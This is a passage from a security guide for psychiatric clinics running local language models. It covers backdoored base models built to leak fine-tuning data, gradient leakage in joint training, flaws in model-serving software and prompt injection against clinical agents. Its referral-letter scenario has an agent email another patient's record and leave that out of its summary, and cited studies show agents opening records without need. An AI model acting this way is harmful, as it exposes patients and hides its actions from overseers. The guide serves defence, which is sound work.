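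Some newer unlearning methods, such as *KUDA* (2026), appear to withstand quantisation better. Retraining without the data is a simpler way to avoid the problem, because the new model has no suppressed content for quantisation to restore. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), quantising a retrained model to 4 bits raised only one of its four memorisation scores, by 2.8 points. Whichever method a clinic uses, it should test the quantised file it plans to install, because a test at full precision can miss content that quantisation restores.

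### Backups, shared adapters and phones

A clinic should guard its model files, including the intermediate copies that training programs save, as carefully as the records they came from, whatever the files' legal status. The intermediate copies are easy to forget on a shared drive. After removing a patient's data, the clinic should delete earlier versions of the model from its servers and backups. If it has to keep an old version, for example to investigate a harmful answer, it should encrypt that version and restrict access to it.

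Sending an adapter to another hospital gives the recipient everything it stored, and merging or quantising it first offers little protection. Withholding the file may not be enough if a partner can see the model's internal values during joint training. In *VeilTune*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used such values from just 32 texts to copy a text classifier's adapter, and the copy agreed with the original on 99.2% of test inputs. They did not recover the classifier's training data, but an attacker with a working copy can query it in private.

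Phones are the hardest case because the clinic can't delete old versions of the model from them. If the clinic publishes a retrained model after a patient withdraws consent, every user who kept the old file can compare the two. If it doesn't, the current model still contains what it learned from that patient. This is another reason to train phone apps on simulated conversations.

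## Base models built to leak later training data

A malicious supplier can make training data much easier to extract by adding a backdoor to the base model before a clinic downloads it. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. In this attack, the trigger makes the model repeat training text, including text the clinic later uses to fine-tune it.

In *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built backdoors into four open models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 3 to 32 billion weights. They then fine-tuned the models as an unsuspecting customer would, and recovered much of the fine-tuning data just by querying them.

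### How the backdoor carries over to new data

Each training example pairs an input, such as a question or a transcript, with an answer. Acting as the supplier, the researchers started with 5,000 public examples. They added examples in which the prompt was a secret instruction plus one word, and the answer was a public input beginning with that word. Another 400 examples taught the model to decline if no input began with the word. The tampering did no visible damage, as the Qwen model with 7 billion weights scored 71.3% on a standard test of general knowledge both with and without the backdoor.

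Acting as the customer, the researchers fine-tuned the models for five passes on 5,000 different examples, either general instructions or a mixture that included financial questions. Fewer than 1% of these inputs had appeared in the supplier's data. When the researchers then gave the models the secret instruction, the models produced the customer's inputs.

This works because chat training data marks which parts the user wrote and which the model should write. If the training program computes the loss on the whole text, the model also learns to predict the user's part. Someone querying the finished model can't normally access those predictions, because the serving program only has the model generate its own part. The backdoor makes the model respond to a trigger by writing what it predicts a user would write. It isn't tied to particular sentences, so it also works for user inputs the model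 learns later.

Zhang and colleagues checked this explanation by comparing the model's predictions for the next word after "Please" in a user's text and in its own reply to the secret instruction. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of predictions, which is zero when they match, was 0.61 without the backdoor and 0.11 with it.

### How much of the data came out

An outside attacker would not know how the private inputs begin, but could guess common opening words. The 50 most common in public data sets started 88.5% of the general instructions and 96.4% of the financial set. The researchers sampled 2,000 outputs for each word that the model appeared to recognise and recovered up to 76.3% of the 5,000 inputs word for word. With the largest model, the share rose to 94.9% when they knew every opening word and how many inputs began with it. That took a million outputs, or 200 per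 input.

Generating 2,000 outputs for each of fifty opening words takes 100,000 queries, nearly seven times the number of conversations that the European hospital system described earlier handled in five months, so a hospital would probably notice the attack. But a smaller attack can still do harm. A version of the backdoor that needs no opening word recovered 41.3% of the general instructions with 15,000 outputs, compared with 5.0% for a model without a backdoor. An attacker could spread that many queries over several months and accounts.

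The attacker also has to tell the recovered inputs from ones the model invented. Repeated outputs help with this, because a model is more likely to produce a memorised text many times than an invented one.

None of the data was clinical. Long therapy transcripts might be harder to recover in full, because copying errors usually occurred near the beginning and many sessions begin with similar greetings. A partial transcript could still identify a patient.

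The attack also seems poorly suited to random strings. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, planted secrets such as access keys in three training sets, including one of medical questions and answers. An attack of this kind recovered none of the secrets, while malicious code in the model's files recovered nearly all of them. A backdoor in the weights may therefore be less likely to expose a patient's phone number than an account of their marriage, which would do little to protect a psychiatric clinic's notes.

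### Which local deployments are exposed

The attack works only if the clinic's training computes the loss on the inputs and the supplier can query the finished model.

If only staff can reach the server, the supplier can't meet the second requirement without an accomplice or a stolen login. This is the strongest protection local deployment offers against this attack, but it ends if the hospital later opens access, for example by connecting the same model to a patient portal, because the backdoor remains in the model.

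The supplier of the base model can query the fine-tuned model through a patient-facing app as an ordinary user. The clinic can limit the number of queries only if the model runs on the clinic's own server. An app that displays only a diagnosis would hide leaked text from a casual user, but not from someone who had extracted the model file.

A model that the clinic shares with partners or publishes is just as exposed, because the supplier may be able to get a copy. The supplier also has to recognise it as a descendant of the tampered base, which the clinic may not name. Zhang and colleagues therefore planted a second trigger that makes the model give a fixed, meaningless reply. Two fine-tuned descendants gave that reply in 99% and 81% of attempts, and models without this trigger never did.

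### Computing the loss on the answers only

The most promising defence removes the first requirement. The clinic can tell the training program to ignore the input when it computes the loss, so that the model reads a transcript without learning to predict it. Zhang and colleagues tested this using a match score for each output:

match = 2|p| / (|x| + |r|)

Here x is the closest training input, r is the model's output, p is the longest opening that x and r share, and the bars stand for length. A perfect copy scores 100%. If both texts are 100 tokens long and the output diverges from the input after 50, it scores 50%. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on general instructions, with ten outputs for each opening word.

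| Model and training | Average match | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 13.4% | 27.4% |
| Backdoor, all weights trained | 29.8% | 63.5% |
| Backdoor, adapter trained | 30.6% | 63.1% |
| Backdoor, quantised to 8 bits after training | 30.2% | 66.0% |
| Backdoor, loss on answers only | 5.2% | 14.3% |

Adapters and 8-bit quantisation made almost no difference. Ignoring the inputs during training lowered the match below that of a model that had no backdoor but had trained on the inputs. This result comes from only one model and one data set, but it fits the way training works.

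The defence protects only what is in the input, so it suits a diagnostic model better than one that drafts notes. In a note, the patient's history is part of the answer, and a supplier could try to design a backdoor that repeats answers instead of inputs. A model trained to reply like a therapist falls in between, since therapists often repeat what a patient has just told them.

A clinic can also train on the inputs without meaning to. The experiment used TRL, a popular training library from Hugging Face, whose default at the time was to compute the loss on both inputs and outputs. According to Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the default now depends on the data's format. If each example has separate fields for the prompt and the completion, the loss covers only the completion. If the example is a conversation with labelled turns, the loss covers every turn unless the developer turns on a setting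 that limits it to the model's replies. Psychiatric dialogue fits the conversation format, so a clinic that keeps the defaults may train on its patients' words. A reply in the forum thread *MedGemma finetuning* confirms that the tutorial code for Google's medical model also trained on both prompts and answers.

### Why other defences fell short

A customer might look for a backdoor by asking the fine-tuned model, in plain language, to repeat its training data. This worked when the trigger was itself a plain request. A differently worded request recovered 26.7% of the inputs, compared with 4.6% from an untampered model. When the trigger was a meaningless phrase, which a customer couldn't find by trying every possible phrase, the plain request recovered only 6.2%, while the trigger recovered 35.9%.

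More fine-tuning made the leak worse, because the model learned the private inputs better while the backdoor survived. The match score generally rose with each pass through the data and levelled off after seven or eight passes. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes another backdoor, which makes a model reveal its hidden instructions when the input reaches a certain length. It still worked about 40% of the time after fine-tuning on an unrelated task.

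Training the model to refuse malicious requests also did little. It raised the refusal rate from 1.8% to 11.9% in one Llama model, but the attacker could discard the refusals and ask again.

Differential privacy stopped the attack in a test on mathematics problems, cutting the average match from 50.9% to about 1% even at settings with a very weak formal guarantee. But the model's accuracy on new problems fell from 14.0% to between 1.2% and 4.6%, which would make the fine-tuning almost pointless. Accuracy might fall less on tasks that depend less on exact reasoning, so this result doesn't rule out differential privacy for clinical use.

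### Leaks through joint training

In federated learning, a central server sends every hospital the same model, each hospital trains it on its own patient data and sends back the changes, and the server combines them. These changes can expose patient text before anyone queries the finished model.

The basic weakness is visible in a single artificial neuron that computes h = w·x + b, where x is the list of numbers representing a piece of text, w is the neuron's weights and b is a constant called the bias. If L is the loss, the gradients are

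∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂h) x and ∂L/∂b = ∂L/∂h

Dividing the first by the second gives x exactly, and the server can then look up which words x represents. In normal training, many texts pass through the same neuron and their gradients mix. A malicious server can design the model so that it keeps the gradients separate.

LoRA adapters lack the kind of neuron this division needs. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) gets around this by tampering with both the base model and the adapters. The tampering makes the gradient for each column of an adapter's matrix B come almost entirely from the token at one chosen position in the text. A rank-4 adapter therefore reveals four tokens, and rank-4 adapters in four layers reveal 16.

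The researchers tested the attack on small, older language models that sort short texts such as news items and reviews. With texts of 16 tokens, they recovered nearly every token from most models. The rate fell to about 80% with 32 tokens, and to between 42% and 52% when a hospital's update combined 64 short texts. The records in the Yale study averaged about 825 tokens, so this attack would probably recover only fragments of a clinical note. A server that targeted the start of the note might still get the patient's name and date of birth.

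Many joint projects use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of all the updates. Sami and colleagues defeated it by sending the tampered adapters to the target and blank ones to everyone else. The blank adapters produced updates of zero, so the sum was the target's update. Hospitals could detect this by comparing checksums, short codes computed from a file that change if the file does. Clipping, which limits the size of the gradients, also stopped the attack, but adding noise or discarding 99% of the values did not.

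The tampered model is useless for its official task, so a hospital would have a good chance of noticing a problem if it tested the model before training. Waiting for poor results after training would be too late, because the attack needs only one round of training.

*From Efficiency to Leakage* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a stealthier attack that leaves the model's performance intact. The server supplies a special adapter for the layer where text enters the model, and the adapter steers each training text to its own neuron. The attack recovered 59% to 79% of the training texts with their meaning largely preserved. One of the four data sets came from questions about medical records. The attack relies on the server choosing the adapter's design and starting values, so hospitals could remove the main way in by agreeing on these themselves.

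*SOMP* (2026) shows that even a passive server, one that follows the rules, can try to reconstruct text from the updates it receives. *TIGER* (2026) notes that tampering with the model allows much stronger extraction but is easier to detect if participants can inspect the model. Adapters give some protection against a passive server, since one established attack works on them only if a training batch has no more tokens than the adapter's rank, which is usually 64 or less.

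The risk is therefore highest for hospitals that accept the model and adapters from a coordinator they have little reason to trust and send back updates without checking what they received. A hospital that trains alone sends no updates, so MineGrad can't reach its records.

### What a checksum and a known publisher prove

A matching checksum shows that a downloaded file is identical to the one the publisher listed, and a digital signature adds evidence of who published it. Both help against tampering between the publisher and the user, but neither shows what the publisher trained the model to do. In the attack by Zhang and colleagues, the checksum would match because the publisher is the attacker.

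Deliberate tampering is less likely in models from a well-known publisher, which has a reputation to lose and many outside researchers studying its models, though an employee or an intruder could still do it. This assurance doesn't cover versions made by others, so a clinic that downloads a ready-quantised copy or a medical adaptation from an unfamiliar account is also trusting that account.

Tools for finding backdoors are improving. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes work towards a practical scanner for open-weight models. According to The Hacker News (2026), the scanner relies on three signs of how a trigger affects a model's internal behaviour, and Microsoft says it raises few false alarms. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) instead feeds a model's answers back to it as new prompts, which exposed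 hidden behaviour more reliably than repeating a fixed prompt.

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) tests a third approach, which gives a language model a one-page summary of how fine-tuning changed a small model's weights. The language model flagged 40 of 47 models with a backdoor and 7 of 320 clean ones, but found none of the backdoors in LoRA adapters. The test backdoor redirected web requests in computer code, so the result may not carry over to a backdoor that repeats patient text. The method also needs a trusted earlier version of the model for comparison, which a clinic won't have if it suspects the base model itself.

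Zhang and colleagues planted every backdoor in their study themselves and report none in models released by others. Their work shows that the attack is practical, but not how often anyone uses it. A lack of reported cases would be weak reassurance, because a tampered model can pass the usual tests and its trigger can be any phrase. For most clinics, an original model from a major publisher still looks like a safer starting point than a medical version from an unknown account, even if the medical version scores a little higher.

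## Weak points in the machine that runs the model

Patient conversations can leak from the computer that runs the model, even if the clinic starts from a trustworthy base model and trains it carefully. The computer copies each conversation several times, and in 2026 researchers found serious flaws in all the common programs for serving models.

### Where one conversation leaves copies

Suppose a psychiatrist records a session, a speech program transcribes it, and a language model on the clinic's server drafts a note. The clinic intends to keep only the note, but unless someone has configured the system carefully, the clinic may also keep the following.

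| Copy | What it holds | When it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Audio file | Both voices and everything they said | When somebody deletes it |
| Transcript | The full text, sometimes also in a temporary folder | When somebody deletes every version |
| Prompt log | The transcript, the request and the model's answer | When the retention period ends, if the clinic has set one |
| Attention cache | The model's working notes on each token | When the program reuses the memory, unless it saves the cache to disk |
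| Graphics memory | Fragments of the latest computation | When another program overwrites it or the system clears it |
| Swap file | Parts of memory that the operating system moved to disk | When the system overwrites that part of the disk |
| Search index | Passages from the note and numerical summaries of them | When the clinic deletes the entry or rebuilds the index |
| Backup | Any of the files above | When the backup expires, perhaps months later |

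The attention cache is probably the least familiar of these. As a model reads, it computes two lists of numbers for each token in every layer, the key and the value, and keeps them so that it doesn't have to repeat the work for each new word it writes. Take Phi-3.5-mini with the dimensions assumed earlier, 32 layers that are each 3,072 numbers wide. At 2 bytes per number, one token takes up

2 × 32 × 3,072 × 2 = 393,216 bytes

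A fifty-minute session might come to 10,000 tokens, and its cache would fill about 3.9 gigabytes, twice the size of the model at 4 bits per weight. On a laptop with little memory, the operating system may move part of the cache to the swap file, where it can remain after the program closes.

Cached keys and values are easy to turn back into words. In the first layer, they depend only on the token and its position, so someone with the weights can compute them for every token in the vocabulary and find the match. Aroua and colleagues warn that saved caches can reveal whole telemedicine transcripts to unauthorised staff, for example during debugging. They add that a shared assistant may bring one patient's details into another's conversation if sessions are poorly separated.

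Some serving programs write caches to disk. llama.cpp, for example, can save and restore them, and until recently it did not check the saved files properly. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-43629* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability list of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes how an attacker who can write to the cache folder could use a tampered file to corrupt memory and possibly run code.

Training and data preparation also leave copies of patient data. Tahera and colleagues point out that attackers familiar with hospital systems know where to look for temporary exports and the output of failed jobs.

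### Servers that anyone can reach

By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on and requires no password. To share a model between consulting rooms, a clinic has to open Ollama to its network, and a wrong setting can expose it to the internet. Strangers can then use the model, install others and perhaps upload the clinic's fine-tuned weights to their own server.

The security company Rapid7 examined the model lists of 7,675 open Ollama servers on 10 November 2026 and found signs of outsiders on 4,209 of them (54.8%), according to Cornelißen's *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (2026). On 3,091 servers, the list contained names that outsiders apparently use as markers. Some dated from June, so nobody had removed them in five months. On 55 servers, names contained encoded paths to files such as password lists, though Rapid7 could not tell whether the attackers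 had obtained the files.

Cornelißen also reports that on 79% of the servers, the list of models included at least one that runs in Ollama's own cloud. Even without an attacker, a clinician who picked such a model by mistake could send a patient's conversation to an outside company while believing that it stayed in the building. Ollama has a setting that turns these models off.

Estimates of the number of exposed Ollama servers vary widely. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the scanning company Censys, counted 175,108 different hosts over 293 days, but 36% of them appeared only once. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) found 10,600 public hosts in September 2025, of which 1,500 answered a test question. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) put the number at about 300,000 in May 2026. The counts cover different periods and probably use different definitions, so they do not show a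 trend.

Censys' count of exposed servers running AI-related software of any kind rose by 63% in nine months, to 267,915 in July 2026, as Hinton (2026) reports in *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw*. Censys cautions that exposure alone doesn't prove that anyone has broken in. The totals also don't show how many of the servers belong to clinics.

A server hidden from the internet can still be attacked through a browser inside the clinic. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) describes a case involving NVIDIA software that can use a local Ollama server. An attacker's web address can point first to a website and later to a machine on the visitor's own network, so that the browser sends the page's commands to that machine. A web page could have used this method to plant lasting instructions in the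 local model. A clinic should therefore require a login to the server even from computers inside its own network.

### Flaws in the serving software

The flaw most relevant to patient conversations is one Cyera found in Ollama. When someone uploaded a model file, Ollama relied on the data size declared in the file without checking it. If the declared size was too large, Ollama read into neighbouring memory and copied what it found into a new model, which the attacker could then send to another server. The attack required three requests and no password. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), published on 4 May, lists other users' conversations among the data that might leak and rates the flaw's severity 9.1 out of 10.

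Ollama's developers fixed this vulnerability in version 0.17.1. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, has recorded another memory leak in Ollama's quantisation code that attackers can also exploit without logging in.

Other flaws affect only clinics that use a particular feature. llama.cpp has a component that spreads one model over several computers. Before version b8492, anyone who could connect to this component could take over the machine running it, according to the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-34159* (2026). INCIBE's *CVE-2026-34159* (2026) rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity, but a clinic with a single server has no reason to run the component. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) describes a flaw in vLLM, a serving program built for many users at once. A malicious video link could run commands on the server, but only if the clinic had installed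 a model that processes video. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-43631* (2026) describes a llama.cpp flaw that exists only when an energy-saving option is on. Turning off unused features would have protected a clinic from all three flaws before any fix existed.

More flaws are likely. At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2026, researchers presented ten in llama.cpp alone (Underhill, 2026, *DEF CON 34*). The number partly reflects how closely people now examine the software. That scrutiny should make it safer for clinics that install updates but more dangerous for those that don't, because attackers can read the same reports.

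### Model files that run code

A model file needs to contain only numbers and a description of how they fit together. Some older formats can also contain program instructions, which the computer runs when it loads the file. The safetensors format avoids this by storing only the numbers and the description. But a downloaded model may also come with separate program files, and serving programs normally have a setting that blocks them from running.

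OSV's *GHSA-2pc9-4j83-qjmr* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, reported on 21 January that vLLM ran code supplied with a model even when the user had forbidden it. The flaw's severity score was 8.8. Version 0.14.0 contained a fix, but according to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-4944*, version 0.14.1 still ignored the user's choice for two types of model. Malicious code of this kind is more dangerous than a backdoor in the weights because it can read any file the serving program can access and runs before anyone asks the model a question.

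A file format that holds only data can still be unsafe if the program reading it has a bug. Ollama and llama.cpp use such a format, GGUF. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026) describes how a malformed GGUF file could make llama.cpp write the attacker's data over other parts of memory. The developers had already fixed a similar bug in the same source file but had missed some places.

### Text recovered from the search index

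Record search usually relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage. The program converts the clinician's question into an embedding q and returns the passages whose embeddings d are most similar:

similarity(q, d) = q · d / (|q| |d|)

The search works only because an embedding captures much of what the passage says. Someone who has stolen the index and can run the same embedding model can try to recover a passage by guessing a sentence, computing its embedding, and keeping any change of wording that brings it closer to the stolen one. Aroua and colleagues warn that attackers can reconstruct private narratives by inverting embeddings. Short passages are probably the easiest to recover because their embeddings use just as many numbers to represent fewer words.

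A thief often won't need to go to this trouble. Many indexes store the original passage next to its embedding, since the search has to give the model readable text. Anyone who reaches an unprotected server with record search can also ask it questions, which SentinelLABS calls "a direct path from external prompt to internal data". Cornelißen reports that Rapid7 found embedding models on 28% of the servers it scanned and suspects that many of those servers are connected to internal documents.

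The index therefore needs the same access rules as the records. When a clinic deletes a psychiatric note, it should delete the note's passages and embeddings too.

### Graphics memory and lost devices

*LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, January 2024) showed that one program could read data that another had left in a graphics processor's fast local memory. The flaw affected processors from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm. The security company Trail of Bits also lists Imagination in its own announcement, *LeftoverLocals* (2024). According to a repost of *LeftoverLocals*, one AMD card running a model with 7 billion weights leaked about 181 megabytes per question, enough to reconstruct the model's answer with high precision.

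The attacker's program had to be running on the same machine at the same time, as SecurityWeek noted. This makes the flaw a minor worry for a clinic with a dedicated server and a more serious one for a university hospital where several research groups share a machine. Some systems may still lack the fix. Freexian's *CVE-2023-4969* shows that the maintainers of one older release of Debian, a version of Linux, classed the flaw as minor and left it unfixed.

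If a laptop without disk encryption is lost, whoever finds it can read the audio, transcripts, logs, swap file and search index, and can copy the model's weights. Full-disk encryption prevents this if the laptop was switched off and the password is strong. It does much less for a server that runs day and night, because the operating system decrypts files for any program with permission to open them, including an intruder's. Backups on a separate drive need their own encryption.

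### Attacks in late 2026

Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers combine automated hacking tools with cheap open models. The NCSC stresses that none of the weaknesses they exploit are new, so familiar precautions still work. But a small clinic can rely less on its obscurity for protection when attackers can try one more server with almost no extra money or effort.

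On 1 December, the NCSC warned of "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to install fixes within hours. These general warnings do not show how much more often a clinic should expect an attack, but they do suggest that monthly updates are now too slow for a server that outsiders can reach.

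### Which control stops which failure

| Control | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Network isolation, with a login | Strangers using the model or exploiting the server from outside | Misuse by staff; infected computers inside the clinic, if they have a valid login |
| Blocking outgoing connections | Downloads of an attacker's model, uploads of stolen memory, accidental use of cloud models | Theft by someone with physical access |
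| Disk encryption | Reading a lost or discarded device | Intruders on a running machine |
| Short log retention | Theft of old conversations from logs | Conversations in progress and other copies |
| Signed files in a safe format | Substituted files and code that runs on loading | Backdoors in the weights, flaws in the program that reads the file |
| Prompt patching | Attacks on known flaws | Unknown flaws and wrong settings |

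A clinic has to check that isolation works. Many people run Ollama through Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way on any machine. Cornelißen warns that Docker can route traffic around a common Linux firewall, so a server may remain open even though its owner has blocked the connection. Trying to connect from an outside network, such as a mobile phone's, can reveal this. Isolation also makes patching harder, because somebody has to carry updates to a machine that can't download them.

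The longer a clinic keeps its logs, the more a thief can take. A clinic that processes 20 sessions a day, 250 days a year, accumulates 25,000 transcripts in five years if it never clears its logs. If it deletes them after seven days, it holds at most 140. The clinic needs some history to detect misuse, but it can record who used the model and when without keeping what the patient said.

### When a contracted service is safer

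Hosted services have central monitoring and limits on use, and the large AI companies employ dedicated security teams, as SentinelLABS points out. A provider can also fix a flaw for all its customers at once. In a small clinic, the person responsible for the server may be a contractor who visits once a month. If the clinic opens its server to the internet so that clinicians can work from home, it can easily end up with less protection than a good provider offers.

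The provider's main disadvantage is that it receives the conversations. It may hold transcripts from hundreds of clinics, which makes it a more attractive target, and the clinic cannot inspect its systems closely or be sure that it has deleted a file. A breach at a provider would affect more people, but an individual patient has more reason to care how likely their own transcript is to leak than how many others leak with it. A leak may well be more likely from a neglected server in the clinic's back office.

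Aroua and colleagues describe processors that keep data encrypted in memory except inside a protected area, so a provider's administrators can't read the conversations their machines are processing. These processors do not protect against a stolen clinic password or a log that the service keeps elsewhere.

Local hosting has the clearest advantage when the machine needs no network connection. None of the remote attacks described above can reach an encrypted laptop that stays offline, and a clinician working alone may need nothing more. Once several people share a server, the clinic needs someone who can install an urgent fix the same day, even on holidays. A clinic that can't arrange this would probably protect its patients better by using a well-run contracted service that deletes conversations promptly, or a model that a larger hospital hosts for it.

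## Prompt injection in agents that read patient records

An attacker can sometimes get patient data out of a well-maintained server without exploiting a software flaw, by placing a hostile instruction in text that the model reads. This attack, called prompt injection, is most dangerous when the model is an agent with tools such as record search or email.

An attacker can inject an instruction directly, by typing it into the conversation, or indirectly, by putting it in material that the model reads later. In a system connected to patient records, that material could be an imported note or an outside document, as Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*. Attackers can also hide instructions in images, metadata or invisible characters, according to *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, so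 staff who open the file may see nothing unusual.

### Why models confuse instructions with data

A database program can receive a command separately from the data it applies to, so a patient's name can't run as a command. A language model instead receives the clinic's standing instructions, the clinician's question and a retrieved letter as one sequence of tokens, and predicts the next token from the whole sequence. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes language models as having no built-in distinction between instructions and data. The agency thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection, according to ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*.

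Developers try to add the distinction afterwards by using markers to label each part of the text as coming from the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning, and training the model to give text from tools less authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models keep track of these markers. They wrapped identical web text in different markers and trained a classifier to recognise each marker's effect on a model's internal activity. They then marked a whole conversation, including the model's own reasoning, as the user's text. The classifier still gave the reasoning an average probability of 85% of being the model's own.

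The model apparently identifies the speaker largely by how the text sounds. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak secret data, the success rate was 2% where the classifier measured the least confusion about the speaker and 70% where it measured the most. This is a problem for clinical records because letters between doctors are full of legitimate instructions. A request to stop one drug and repeat a blood test is meant for the clinician, but it may sound much like a command to the agent.

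### How a referral letter could expose another patient

Suppose a psychiatric clinic runs an agent on its own server, and the agent can search every record and send email. An attacker sends the clinic a referral letter with a hidden instruction. When a clinician asks for a summary of the referral, the agent retrieves the letter, treats the instruction as part of its task, opens another patient's record and emails the contents to the attacker. It then gives the clinician an accurate summary that doesn't mention the email.

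| Step | What could stop the attack | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The letter enters the record | Software that removes hidden text and flags suspicious passages | The instruction is visible but worded like a clinical note |
| The agent reads the letter | A separate model without tools reads it and passes on only fixed fields, such as name and medication | The fields contain false information |
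| The model follows the instruction | A model trained to resist injection, or a detector | The attacker finds new wording |
| The agent opens another patient's record | The record system limits the session to one patient | The attacker wants the record of the patient in the letter |
| The agent sends the email | No sending tool, a fixed list of recipients, or a clinician's approval | The clinician approves without reading |
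| The summary hides what happened | Someone checks the log of records opened and messages sent | The data has already left |

Limits on which records the agent can read and what it can send are the most dependable safeguards, because ordinary software can enforce them whatever the model does. A clinician who reads the summary is a weak safeguard, because an attack can make the agent leave its harmful action out. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which most tasks required attackers to make an agent do something harmful and also keep it out of the agent's final answer. Attackers succeeded in 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts, with some successes against each of the 13 models.

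Running the model locally doesn't prevent this, because the clinic's own server sends the email. Other tools can also leak data. An agent that fetches web pages can put patient details in the address it requests, and a report can leak them the same way if it loads an image from an outside site. Even a note saved inside the clinic can leak data if the wrong person can read it through a patient portal. Removing the record-search tool helps, but the agent may still disclose passages from a search index or text that the model memorised in training.

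### Why patients' words are untrusted input

A patient can say or type something that an agent treats as an instruction. This would be a direct injection in a self-screening app, where the patient is the user, and an indirect injection if a clinician's agent reads a transcript of the session. Anyone else in the room, such as a partner in couples therapy, can do the same.

A few patients may have a reason to try prompt injection, such as wanting a particular prescription, a favourable report for a custody case or a look at a spouse's notes. Most have no such intention, but an agent that can send messages might act on an innocent remark like "tell my sister I'm doing better". A clinician can believe everything a patient says even though the software treats it as untrusted input and prevents it from opening a record or sending a message.

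### Leaked records and altered reports

Prompt injection can expose patient records, or harm care by changing a summary, diagnosis or treatment recommendation. Most medical studies measure only one of these harms, and a defence that prevents exposure can do almost nothing to prevent the changes that harm care.

In *Why Trust Your Agent?*, Kearns (2026) measured both in an application that writes hospital reports, using synthetic patients and five small commercial models. In the original design, one agent had all the data and every tool. The redesign divided the work among several agents, gave each a list of permitted tools and only the data it needed, and started every request without memory of earlier ones. Kearns ran the same 40 indirect attacks on each model in both designs, placing the instructions in free-text fields or in documents the agents retrieved.

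The redesign reduced disclosures of patient records from seven to zero and stopped all seven attacks that had made the original agent misuse a tool. In six of those seven, the model still tried to use the tool, and the list of permissions blocked it. But attacks through free-text fields still altered the reported Covid-19 diagnosis in 22 of 30 trials, compared with 23 before. These attacks don't require the agent to open another record or use a forbidden tool, because the agent is already meant to write a diagnosis.

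These counts are small. Kearns scored the attacks alone, ran each one once and grouped them by goal only after seeing the results. The original design was also unusually weak because it reused one conversation for everyone's requests. A clinic that starts with a stronger design might gain less.

An agent can also open records unnecessarily when no document contains a hidden instruction. Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026), in *Accessed, never disclosed*, gave five models clinical questions about 100 synthetic patients, along with a tool that revealed the patients' identities but wasn't needed to answer the questions. Under the three strictest of four privacy policies, two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-OSS-120b, used the tool in 24.4% and 10.5% of trials, respectively. Of the two strongest commercial models, Claude Opus 4.8 never used it under these policies, and GPT-5.5 used it only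 under the mildest of the three, in about 0.5% of trials.

In the three models that used the tool most, a plain request led to unnecessary access in about 1% of trials or fewer, but the rate rose to between 43% and 76% when the user claimed, without evidence, to have approval. Under the strictest policy, about half or more of these accesses left no identifying details in the answer. A clinic that checks only answers would miss those, so it also needs to log which records the agent opens.

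### Unsafe clinical advice

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, 2025) reports one of the highest success rates for prompt injection. The study simulated 216 conversations between patients and three low-cost commercial models. In half of them, a program secretly added instructions or invented evidence to the patient's message. The models gave an unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 attacked conversations (94.4%) and in 4 of the 108 without an attack. Two of the models recommended thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient.

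The team also ran the thalidomide scenario five times on each of three leading models of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed every time, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet failed four times. Newer models have since replaced all three. The false text arrived as part of the patient's own message, which gave the attacker more control than someone writing a letter would have. The result is most relevant to a patient-facing app that someone has tampered with. It measures unsafe advice, not how often patient data would leak.

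Attacks through retrieved text were less effective in *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026), the largest medical benchmark. Of its 9,697 cases, 644 contain a direct injection and 582 contain one in a retrieved document. Most of the cases are harmless or ambiguous questions included for comparison. The researchers tested 13 open-weight models, and another model graded the answers for clinical harm from 0 to 4. The table shows some of the results without a defence. Serious harm means a grade of at least 3, and moderate harm a grade of at least 2.

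| Model | Direct: serious harm | Retrieved: serious harm | Retrieved: moderate or worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 70.1% | 12.5% | 60.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 65.7% | 7.8% | 53.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.1% | 20.3% | 57.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86.6% | 37.5% | 59.4% |
| MedGemma-27B | 67.2% | 26.6% | 56.2% |
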